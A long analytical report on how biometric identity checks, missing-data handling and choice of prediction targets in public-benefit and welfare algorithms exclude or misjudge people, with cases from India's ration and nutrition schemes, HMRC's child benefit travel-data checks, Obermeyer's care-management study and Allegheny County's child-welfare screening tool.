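In 2017 the state began reconciling its deliveries with the machines' records. If a shop had received 1,000 kilos and the machine had recorded sales of 800, officials assumed the other 200 were still in stock and sent that much less. Many dealers no longer had the grain, so they had to cut what they stole, what they gave customers, or both. Leakage fell sharply, and so did the rations that households received. Households' rations accounted for roughly a fifth to a third of the reduction in grain sent out.

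In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder published by Ideas for India, Jean Drèze and colleagues argue that the researchers' summaries of these results repeatedly gave the impression of experimental evidence that biometric authentication cut leakage. They are right that the experiment found no such effect. Leakage fell with the later reconciliation, and the evidence for this is mainly a before-and-after comparison. That evidence is still hard to dismiss, because the fall was large and the mechanism is clear, but it also shows that some of the savings came from honest households receiving less.

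The state could have identified the unlinked households in advance, because the gap was in its own database. An agency planning a similar check can count the people without a usable link, help them get one, and wait until few remain before making the check compulsory. It can also investigate a dealer's missing stock before cutting the next delivery.

### Face recognition for India's nutrition rations

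India has since brought biometric checks to a nutrition programme for young children, pregnant women and nursing mothers, run through about 1.4 million village centres called Anganwadis. Since July 2025, workers have had to match a recipient's face in the Poshan Tracker app before handing over take-home rations. To enrol, the recipient confirms her details with a one-time password sent to the phone linked to her Aadhaar number, and the app compares her face with her Aadhaar photo.

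*Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025), a reply to parliament from the Ministry of Women and Child Development, says the identity check is meant to ensure that only the registered person gets the food. A member had asked whether people without phones or internet could still use every service. The ministry answered that the scheme had no entry barriers, but did not explain how such people would receive the password used in the check.

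In *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) describes what happens when either part of the enrolment fails. A 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand lost her rations ten weeks after giving birth. Her Aadhaar photo was eight years old, and the phone linked to her number was with her husband, who was working in Delhi. A pregnant woman in Bihar went four months without rations because her face didn't match. She twice travelled four kilometres to a government office to update the photo, and was told both times that the server was down. LatestLY's *Face Capturing, e-KYC Completed for 75.12 Per Cent of Eligible Beneficiaries* explains that Aadhaar cards for children under five hold no biometric data, so the app checks a parent's face instead. A mother's failed match can therefore deprive her child of food too.

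Rizwan's broader claims need more caution. A researcher found Google's ML Kit in the app, but ML Kit only detects whether a picture contains a face. Its presence doesn't show which software compares faces, though the article treats it as the technology that decides who gets food. The article also concludes that nearly half of those eligible had been "locked out" by the end of 2025. It bases this on ministry figures, also reported in Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme*, showing that 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people received rations through face recognition. That is 59 per cent, not the published 52.68 per cent. More importantly, some of the rest were never refused. Many centres in Jharkhand had no food to distribute for two months, and at least one worker fed children whom the app had excluded.

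South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87 per cent of 43.7 million eligible people had completed the checks by June 2026, leaving 932,322 who had not. Two members of parliament asked how many people had received food late or not at all because of the technology, but the ministry gave no figure.

The match rate is a poor substitute, because it rises when a centre deletes the people who fail. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors who wanted a complete dashboard had instructed them to do this. Suppose 90 of a centre's 100 recipients match and the worker removes eight of the other ten. The rate rises from 90 per cent to 97.8 per cent (90 of 92), although nobody else has matched. The number of eligible people fell from 49.1 million in August 2025 to 43.7 million in June 2026. Some will have left for ordinary reasons, some may have been duplicates, and the later figure counts only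 "active" recipients. Without figures on who left the list and why, nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real. A high rate could reflect either good matching or thorough deletion, so the rates reported by Karnataka (99.94 per cent), Kerala (90.91) and Arunachal Pradesh (74.99) are hard to compare.

One supervisor also warned workers that future supplies would depend on how many people passed the face check. If officials do this, each failed match will reduce the food available in the village, repeating the problem with Jharkhand's reconciliation.

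### Losing the other ways to prove identity

An identity check that rejects one person in ten does much less harm when there is another way to pass. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people who could not prove their identity online would have to visit an office to apply for benefits or change their bank details, which many had previously done by phone. After protests, it restored phone applications in April and planned to send only callers flagged by its fraud checks to an office. This design is better, but who has to travel now depends on what triggers a flag. If a new phone number or address does, the people sent to an office will be those who have recently moved or changed numbers.

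The British government announced in September 2025 that workers would need a new digital identity to prove their right to work. In January 2026 it dropped that requirement but kept its plan to make right-to-work checks digital. The change helps people who have a passport or an electronic visa. A citizen who has no passport and no smartphone will be affected more by which other evidence employers will have to accept.

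### Choices that reduce the harm

Accepting several kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two methods each reject 15 per cent of genuine applicants independently, only about 2 per cent fail both, but if they reject the same people, the second method adds nothing. Phone and address records both go out of date when people move, so a choice between them would do little for someone who has recently moved, while accepting a lease or a bank card would help more.

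In February 2026, an app update in India let pregnant and nursing women use a voter card, bank passbook, passport or ration card in place of Aadhaar. A supervisor has to approve each case, so women can still be held up if the supervisor is slow.

The alternatives can also depend on one another. Hindustan Times' *SC refuses to entertain plea against PDS denial to those excluded* (2026) covers a petition on behalf of people in West Bengal who were denied rations after officials removed them from the electoral roll. The Supreme Court told the petitioners to go to the high court. An agency can prevent a gap in one register from spreading to another by not making a benefit depend on a list kept for a different purpose.

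Temoshok and colleagues recommend *trusted referees* for people who can't provide any standard combination of evidence. These are trained staff who can decide a case on its circumstances. People who may need one include older people, homeless people and people with no bank account or little credit history. If an applicant's details only partly match the records, the referee must look at evidence that explains the difference. For example, an applicant who has recently moved could show a licence with her old address together with her new lease. If no records exist, the referee may compare further documents with the strongest one the applicant has.

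The standard also allows an *applicant reference*, someone who vouches for the applicant. This person must first prove their own identity to at least the same level, which is a problem for applicants whose friends and relatives also have thin records.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* requires providers to have some way of handling exceptions but lets them choose what it is, so a service can meet the standard without offering referees who can make exceptions. A buyer who wants referees should therefore put them in the contract, with a maximum waiting time and an option that doesn't require a video call. The contract should also require controls against bribery and collusion, since a referee could grant exceptions for money.

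An offline fallback keeps the service running when the network fails. Poshan Tracker can match faces without a connection, and workers can upload records of food distribution up to five days later. These features don't help when the photo is outdated, the password goes to an absent husband's phone or the device is broken. In those cases, the worker needs a paper procedure and permission to hand over the food. The ministry's "nominee" option helps women who can't travel by letting them send someone else to collect their rations, provided they have already enrolled.

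The most important rule for an existing benefit is that a failed match alone should not stop it. Failed matches are weak evidence of fraud when most applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 500 of them are impostors, and the check catches every impostor but also rejects genuine people at Marmot's rate of 10.5 per cent. It would reject about 1,000 genuine people and 500 impostors, so two-thirds of those rejected would be honest. The US standard already has a narrow rule of this kind. A provider that searches a whole database for duplicate faces or fingerprints can't refuse anyone because of an apparent match until a person has reviewed it.

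If an agency keeps paying during a review, some impostors will collect for longer. For a monthly food ration, that loss is small compared with the harm of cutting off a pregnant woman, but an agency might reasonably hold a large one-off payment until the review ends. In July 2026 the Calcutta High Court gave interim protection to a man who feared losing his rations after his name disappeared from the electoral roll (Das, 2026, *Can Deletion From Electoral Roll Justify Denial Of Ration?*). An agency can write the same protection into its own rules, so that people don't need a court order to keep their rations while officials check who they are.

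## Deciding what a missing record means

An agency that keeps paying while it checks a case must still decide what a missing record means. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit. In autumn 2025 it wrote to a mother in Belfast that she had left for Italy in May and that "we have no record of your return". According to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, she had flown home through Dublin and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland, where there are no UK passport checks. HMRC was right that it had no record of her return, but it had already stopped her payments because it took the gap as a sign that she might have emigrated.

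### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. Suppose the county that ranked Norma for home help also uses a mobility score, from 0 for no difficulty to 100 for severe difficulty, and many residents have no score.

- The scores are *missing completely at random* if everyone has the same chance of a gap, for example because a scanner skipped pages here and there.
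- They are *missing at random* if other recorded data account for the gaps. Some clinics may have started recording the score only last year, and each file names the clinic. The term is misleading, since gaps of this kind can be very uneven between groups.
- They are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing score itself, or on something else that nobody recorded. Norma has no score because her bad hips keep her away from the clinic.

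*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) formally defines three kinds of missing data for lending. Repayment data is missing for refused applicants because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Let *a* be acceptance, *X* the applicant's recorded attributes and *y* repayment. Repayment is missing completely at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a), which would require the lender to accept people by lottery. It is missing at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), as when the lender follows its scorecard strictly. It is missing not at random if acceptance still depends on *y* once *X* is known. This can happen when staff override the scorecard because of something the model has no data on, such as a court judgment for debt.

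How the county should handle a missing record depends on why it is missing. If a scanner lost the pages, the county can leave out the incomplete files, and its results will only be less precise. If the gaps come from differences between clinics, it can estimate a score from people whose other data are similar. Neither method works for Norma, because people who get to the clinic tend to have better hips than she does.

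*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) points out that the data alone can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random. Suppose 60 of 100 older residents have mobility scores, with an average of 50. The other 40 might average 50 or 80, and the county's table would look the same. To find out, the county has to get some of the missing scores, for instance by sending a nurse to a random sample of the 40.

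Knowing how the records were collected also helps. *From Administrative Chaos to Analytical Cohorts* (2025) examined a university's files, in which many students had no entry for the type of school they came from. The decade and province of enrolment predicted almost perfectly who had a gap, because the university had never collected the information from earlier students. The paper treats this as a challenge to the idea of data missing at random. The gaps arguably fit the definition, since decade and province are both on file, but filling them in would still be risky because hardly any students from the affected years and places have a recorded school type on which to base an estimate.

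Some gaps, like the one in Norma's medical claims, don't show up as a blank field. *No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026) used a database of business misconduct in which about 67 per cent of companies had no recorded incident since 2007. Some had behaved well, while others were small or private firms that journalists rarely cover. The researchers therefore labelled these companies "unknown" instead of "clean". The county could label Norma's need "unknown" too.

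Jeanselme and colleagues describe three reasons why medical records may have more gaps for some groups. People may have poor access to care. Guidelines may tell doctors to test mainly the groups that earlier research studied, as with heart disease in men. Doctors may also order fewer tests for patients they don't expect to have a condition. A real dataset is likely to have gaps from all three causes, mixed with gaps from clerical errors.

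### Four ways to encode a gap

Suppose the county predicts need as 20 + 0.6 × the mobility score. Norma would score 90 for mobility if anyone measured it, so her predicted need would be 74. The average mobility score is 50, and residents without a score had an average need of 40 in the training data, because most of them were healthy and had no reason to visit a clinic.

| Choice | What it assumes about people with gaps | Norma's predicted need |
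|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete cases | They resemble people with complete files | None |
| Fill in the average | Their missing values are average | 50 |
| Add a "missing" marker | They resemble people who had gaps in training | 40 |
| Use a model that accepts gaps | They resemble people who had gaps in training | About 40 |

Developers can drop incomplete records from training data, but a live system can't drop an applicant. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) advises against dropping records even in training. Its experiments suggested that filling in the gaps gave developers a wider choice of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Deletion can also remove some groups more than others. *FairPrep* (2019) found that in a widely used income dataset, country of birth was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

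FairPrep also found that models were more accurate on the incomplete records than on the complete ones. But the incomplete records included more people who were easy to classify as negative cases, so a model could do well on them overall while misclassifying the few positive cases. A county could get the same result if most residents without a mobility score were healthy.

A marker is an extra column that holds 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it isn't. The software still fills in a number, but the model can learn an adjustment for people with gaps. In the example, the adjustment is −10, which takes Norma from 50 to 40. The marker improves the predictions for most people without a score but makes hers worse. If most people without a score had been too frail to travel, the adjustment would have been positive and would have helped her. Either way, the marker can't distinguish Norma from a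 healthy neighbour whose other data are the same.

Models that accept gaps work similarly. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their mobility score is above 60. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) builds on a method in which the tree can send everyone without a score down whichever branch gives better predictions. The paper adds a penalty for unfairness, so that the software handles the gaps and the fairness target together. This avoids an arbitrary fill-in value, but the tree still learns what a gap usually meant in the past.

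### How the choice changes errors between groups

Jeanselme and colleagues tested several of these choices on the records of 36,296 adults in intensive care. They predicted whether each patient would survive the following week, using the latest results from up to 67 laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. They kept the same type of prediction model and changed only how they handled gaps. Their methods included filling in the average and using a technique called MICE, with or without markers, to estimate each missing result from the patient's other results.

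Markers helped overall. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model with MICE and markers ranked them correctly about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for MICE alone and 75 per cent for the average. One likely reason is that doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Patients who died averaged 7.6 test orders on the first day, against 5.7 for those who survived. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) also notes that whether a patient gets a test reflects the patient's needs and the doctor's decisions. A marker can pick up some of the doctors' judgement, but it may mislead if the hospital changes its rules on testing.

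The results for particular groups were less consistent. The researchers assumed that a hospital could give priority care to 30 per cent of patients, and counted how many high-risk patients the model would leave out. The model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of others when they filled gaps with the average for all patients, but a larger share when they used a separate average for each ethnic group. The two versions had almost identical overall accuracy, at 0.745 and 0.744, so a buyer who saw only those figures would have no reason to prefer either.

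Filling in a group's missing values with its own average can be less accurate than using the population average, even though it seems fairer. This can happen when the group's recorded values come from unusual members. Suppose doctors test people from a minority only when they look very ill, and those tested average 80 on some measure. The untested members average 50, and the whole population averages 55. Filling in the minority's own average would be wrong by 30 points, while the population average would be wrong by only 5. If doctors tested people from every group in the same way, the separate averages would probably be better. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that which method is more accurate can't be determined from the observed data, because it depends on how the gaps arose.

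Markers also had mixed effects. Of the methods tested, MICE with markers gave the smallest difference in accuracy between Black and other patients, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients. These results come from one intensive-care dataset and one simple type of model, so markers may have different effects in welfare or credit. But they show that an auditor has to check every group that matters, because a fix for one group can make things worse for another.

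Newer test designs are closer to what a county would face. *Still More Shades of Null* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) tests the accuracy, fairness and stability of each method when gaps have several causes at once or the pattern of gaps shifts. Salvador and colleagues also included tests in which the share of missing values stayed the same but the cause changed between training and use. A buyer can ask for both kinds of test, though few vendors may have results ready, judging by a review that Jeanselme and colleagues cite. In that review, 65 per cent of papers on machine learning in medicine mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10 per cent stated their assumptions about it and 24 per cent analysed how their handling of it affected the conclusions.

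Software that enforces fairness between groups can't make up for the lost information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) deleted increasing amounts of one group's data and then applied a standard fairness method. The more data was deleted, the harder it became for any model to be both accurate and fair. Requiring equally good predictions for both groups can then force the model to do worse for the group with fuller records. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) recovers some of the loss, to the extent that the pattern of gaps is informative, by letting fairness methods use that pattern, which simply filling in the missing values can discard.

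An auditor who compares several encodings also needs to know how much the results vary by chance. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) studied audits that recommend one of several models. Hiding some people's race and sex from the models changed the recommendation in 37.3 per cent of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8 per cent. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, an encoding may look fairer in a single run by chance, so the auditor should repeat the comparison before choosing it.

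### HMRC's search for parents who had moved abroad

HMRC had a good reason to look for new data. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and most claimants don't have to reconfirm anything until the child turns 16, so people who move abroad without reporting it can collect the benefit for years. Overpayments from all causes came to about £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of spending on the benefit.

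*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC used passenger data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. Airlines submit the data before departure, so they include people who cancelled or missed their flights. HMRC used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared not to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived.

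In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that these claimants still had a British job, and removed 12 per cent of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 of the remaining claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

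For the larger rollout in August 2025, HMRC planned to use experienced staff again, but they weren't available in time. It considered the PAYE check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. The travel data also accidentally covered five years instead of one. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match looked much the same as before. A steady match rate is a weak safeguard, since it doesn't show whether the matches are of the same kind. HMRC could have caught the change by checking the date range of each batch.

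The longer window brought in some very old trips. Simon Pilbrow, who works for the supermarket chain Tesco, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying in and out of Heathrow. The Detail reports that two years later HMRC told him it had no record of his return and stopped his payments. Checking his payroll records would probably have cleared him. HMRC also opened enquiries about children born after the parent had supposedly emigrated, which it could have ruled out by comparing the birth and emigration dates.

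HMRC told the auditors that it made no automated decisions and that staff suspended each payment by hand. But without the PAYE check, those staff had little evidence about where a claimant lived beyond the same travel data. According to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC also suspended payments first because this would prompt claimants to make contact.

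### How often a missing return means emigration

A missing return record is weak evidence that a claimant has emigrated. Suppose 10,000 claimants fly abroad, 1 per cent of them emigrate, and the data miss 2 per cent of the journeys home. The 100 emigrants have no return record, and neither do 198 of the 9,900 claimants who come back. Of the 298 claimants without a return record, only 100, or about 34 per cent, have emigrated, even though the data capture 98 per cent of returns.

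The answer depends heavily on how often the group's returns go unrecorded. If many people come home by a route that the data don't cover, and 20 per cent of returns are missing, there are 1,980 false alarms and only about 5 per cent of missing returns mean emigration. The figures for Northern Ireland were close to this. In a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that 744 (90 per cent) of the 826 people investigated there were eligible. HMRC could have expected this, because people can return to Northern Ireland by flying to Dublin and crossing the land border.

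Checking payroll records as well makes a missing return a more reliable sign of emigration. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who came home have a current British payroll record, as do the 2 per cent of emigrants who kept a British employer. Removing everyone with such a record leaves 79 people who came home and 98 who emigrated, so a missing return now means emigration 55 per cent of the time.

The PAYE check doesn't protect everyone equally, though. All 79 people still wrongly under suspicion lack a payroll record. They include self-employed people and people living on benefits, whom the check can't clear, as The Detail points out. A family with a thin record in one government system is therefore more exposed to an error in another. HMRC is looking at tax returns, benefit files and credit data, but according to the National Audit Office, it hasn't yet found another source that reliably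 improves its assessment of where people live.

### What the pilot and the rollout found

The National Audit Office compared the results on the same basis, counting the people whom the PAYE check removed in both stages.

| Outcome by April 2026 | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
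| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 14,156 people, or 59 per cent of cases, were either eligible or cleared by the PAYE check. The National Audit Office says in its online summary that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That seems too low, because it leaves out the 5,327 people whom the PAYE check cleared after HMRC had suspended them. The pilot also harmed eligible claimants, who made up 39 per cent of the 3,656 people it suspended.

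Dropping the early check explains why so many more people lost payments. It can't by itself explain why the share confirmed as ineligible fell from 54 to 38 per cent, since both percentages include the people the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

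The table only partly supports that explanation. The ineligible share fell by about 16 points, but about 10 of those points correspond to a rise in removals by the PAYE check, which didn't involve a phone call. HMRC also said the later version of the check was less thorough and tended to favour claimants, which fits the figures better. The five-year window may also have contributed by adding old trips by people who still had jobs in Britain. The published totals don't separate these effects.

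"Ineligible" also doesn't always mean that someone had emigrated. HMRC treated a missing reply as proof of ineligibility and ended the claim, so a family that had moved house and never got the letter could lose its benefit. If the demand for documents in the pilot discouraged some eligible people from replying, the 54 per cent is too high, and part of the later fall is an improvement.

Figures from unfinished cases need similar care. By the end of December 2025, according to Marks, only 8 per cent of closed cases had been found ineligible. The figure rose to 41 per cent by the end of February, because HMRC had cleared the eligible people first, and was 39 per cent in late July 2026, when nearly every case had closed. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) still gives an interim figure of over 70 per cent for reinstated payments, whereas the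 nearly final share of claimants confirmed as eligible is 61 per cent.

### The savings and the redesign

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million before costs, against the £128 million it had assumed for the year. Each ineligible claim it found saved roughly £6,300, about what it had expected, but it found around 9,500 of them instead of 20,475. Even if 54 per cent of enquiries had found an ineligible claim, as in the pilot, the same number of enquiries would have found only about 12,800, so most of the shortfall came from opening fewer enquiries than planned, after the problems forced HMRC to stop. A more careful process might well have saved more money.

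Based on the pilot, HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects the savings to be lower. The final return will also depend on the cost of repairing the damage, including handling more than 22,500 phone calls from claimants.

The harm is harder to measure. HMRC couldn't give the auditors an average time for restoring payments. It pointed to the low number of complaints and to its small compensation bill, which was £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026. But people had to show a financial loss or distress to get compensation, and many may not have tried, so the low number of claims is poor evidence that few people suffered.

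HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026 with several changes:

- Staff check PAYE before they contact anyone, and the travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel.
- HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the supposed departure.
- Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and a further month before it decides whether to end the claim.
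- The letters are shorter, and claimants must supply two kinds of evidence instead of four.

The extra month matters most because it lets people answer a question about a missing travel record before they lose any income. It doesn't help people who never see the letter, so HMRC also followed up with calls and texts while it tested the new process on 50 to 100 cases a week.

Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so completed cases were ineligible. This may be an improvement on 39 per cent, but HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases by then, and the first rollout showed how much early results can change. HMRC also proposes to lengthen the search period again to recover some of the lost savings, this time with a safeguard for people whose absence came before their claim. Testing the longer period on a small sample first would be sensible, as would reporting results separately for old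 and recent trips.

### Rules on what an absence may mean

Organisations sometimes give guidance on what a missing record might mean, rather than leaving the decision to a model or a caseworker. In a May 2025 cable, the US State Department told consular officers to consider whether Harvard-bound visa applicants with no online presence, or with private social media accounts, might be evasive, calling their credibility into question. The following month, the department extended checks of online activity to all applicants for student and exchange visitor visas.

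Even if a missing online presence is slightly informative, it may reveal little about any one person. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 applicants have something to hide, and half of those have no online presence, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Of the 5,045 people with no online presence, only 50, or about 1 per cent, have something to hide. That is about ten times the rate among all applicants, but an officer who treated all 5,045 as evasive would be wrong about 99 per cent of them. The people wrongly suspected would be those who are poor, cautious about privacy or uninterested in social media.

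Many US states take nearly the opposite approach in car and home insurance, where companies often use credit data to set prices. Their laws follow a model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators. Under the act, an insurer may treat a customer with no credit history as having neutral credit, or leave credit out and rely on other factors. It may treat the missing history differently only if it shows the state regulator that the absence is related to risk and gets approval for that treatment.

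These options correspond closely to the technical choices. Neutral credit is a fill-in value, leaving credit out means dropping the column, and the third option allows a "missing" marker if the insurer can justify it. An insurer that wants to charge more because of a gap must produce evidence that the gap matters, whereas under the visa guidance, the applicant may have to explain why they have no online presence.

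A public agency could adopt the insurance rule for its own software, but it would need to define "neutral" carefully. Under the model act, the insurer chooses the definition and could set it below the level of a typical customer. Even if neutral meant average, Norma, who repaid her car loan in full, would pay more than a customer whose equally good record was recent enough to count.

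## Choosing what the model should predict

A model's *target* is the quantity it learns to predict. If the target counts contact with an institution, such as bills, visits or investigations, a model can predict it perfectly and still disadvantage people who have little contact. The county's software prioritizes residents with large medical bills for home help. Norma has none because she rarely sees a doctor, so the county could fill every gap in her file correctly and still rank her near the bottom of the list.

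### Two patients with the same illness

Suppose Ana and Beth are equally ill, but Ana lives near a clinic and gets $4,000 of care a year, while Beth can't reach one and gets $1,000. A programme offers a nurse to everyone whose predicted cost of care for next year is above $3,000. If nothing changes, a perfect model predicts $4,000 for Ana and $1,000 for Beth, so only Ana gets the nurse. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal a problem, because both predictions are correct.

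The recorded cost is need multiplied by access. Ana and Beth both need $4,000 of care, but Ana's access is 1 and Beth's is 0.25. Ana would pass the cut-off if she needed $3,000 of care, while Beth would have to need $12,000.

Better data can make this worse. A crude model that used only Ana's and Beth's ages and diagnoses might predict $2,500 for both, which is wrong by $1,500 each time but ranks them equally. Once the developer adds last year's visits, the error falls to zero, but the model ranks Beth below Ana because Beth seldom goes to a clinic.

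### Obermeyer's study of a care-management algorithm

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from an American hospital. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that hospitals used to choose patients for "care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year's insurance claims, and did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

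The researchers had the software's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' later health and costs. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

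The two results are consistent because annual medical costs were $1,801 lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144.

They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded after the software had made its prediction, so the second figure doesn't show the effect of a better target. To test that effect, the researchers trained three models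 on the same data and looked at the patients each one put in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic illnesses (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency and hospital care) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected. The new target was less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to cut spending, because the patients it selected accounted for less of the total cost. The doctors who reviewed the original scores corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

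The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A target that combined health with cost cut this difference by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs or the training method.

This remedy would do less for Norma. A chronic illness enters the data only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the new target still partly measures contact with doctors, though less directly than cost does. Everyone in the study had insurance, and the Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year. Counting diagnoses helps people who see doctors but have less money spent on their care. For someone who hardly sees a doctor, the county needs a measure that doesn't depend on her going to one, such as a nurse's visit or a phone survey about whether she can climb stairs and wash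 herself.

### Later work on medical records

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in other clinical models. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which predictions of intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks were less accurate for poorer patients. It also notes that hospitals have no agreed numerical method for routinely checking their models for bias. Readmission is also a measure of contact with the hospital, so a patient who gets worse at home but can't get back to the hospital looks the same in the data as one who recovered.

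*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) looks for bias in the data before anyone builds the final model. Its metric, AEquity, uses a learning curve, which tracks how a model's performance changes as it gets more examples. A developer could use it to notice that a dataset serves one group badly. AEquity can't replace an outside measure of health, because an illness that no doctor recorded is missing from samples of every size.

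A broader criticism is that hospitals and agencies judge these systems by their predictions when they should judge them by what happens to people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing a model changes how an organisation works, and that an accurate model can still fail to improve anyone's health or income. Buyers therefore have reason to ask the vendor whether patients did better after a hospital began using the model, as well as how well it predicted their costs.

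### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Norma's thin record makes her seem healthier than she is. In child protection, a thin record can also make a family seem safer than it is, while a thick one can lead to an investigation. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of the more serious allegations, so the tool isn't used for those.

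*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes software that estimates, for each child in the home, the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. The software uses county records on everyone named in the child protection report, but not their race. Staff see one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the household. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under about 16, the county investigates by default, and only a supervisor can override this.

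The inputs include records from mental health and addiction services and from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to an Associated Press report published by the Pulitzer Center. Suppose two mothers get the same treatment for depression, one through Medicaid and the other from a therapist she pays herself. The county may have a record of only the first. If that record raises her family's score from 16 to 18, she faces an investigation by default and the other mother doesn't. The second family avoids an unnecessary investigation if the children are safe, but the county could miss the danger if they aren't. Eubanks (2018), who spent a year reporting on the tool for the book *Automating Inequality*, writes that the agency accepts that it oversamples households on public assistance.

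The county has already changed the target once. The first version predicted both removal and a second report to the hotline (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says it stopped predicting second reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For instance, a hostile neighbour can phone twice, whereas removal requires a judge. This was an improvement, but removal still depends on what the agency does. Another difficulty, according to *AI Mismatches*, is that hotline staff focus on a child's immediate safety while the tool predicts a long-term outcome.

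The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited a 2021 version, using data and model weights that the county gave them. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports that the county's rules would label 33 per cent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. The auditors object that the tool predicts the agency's own future actions and also influences them, which creates a feedback loop. They also object to giving a whole household the highest score of any child in it. In their example, three children score 5, 10 and 18, and the family counts as high risk even though the allegation concerns the child who scored 5. Families can't erase old records, so HRDAG (2023) says that these inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on them.

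The county replies that the tool should be compared with what staff did before. Without it, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Investigators never see the score, which weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because the score still affects which families they visit.

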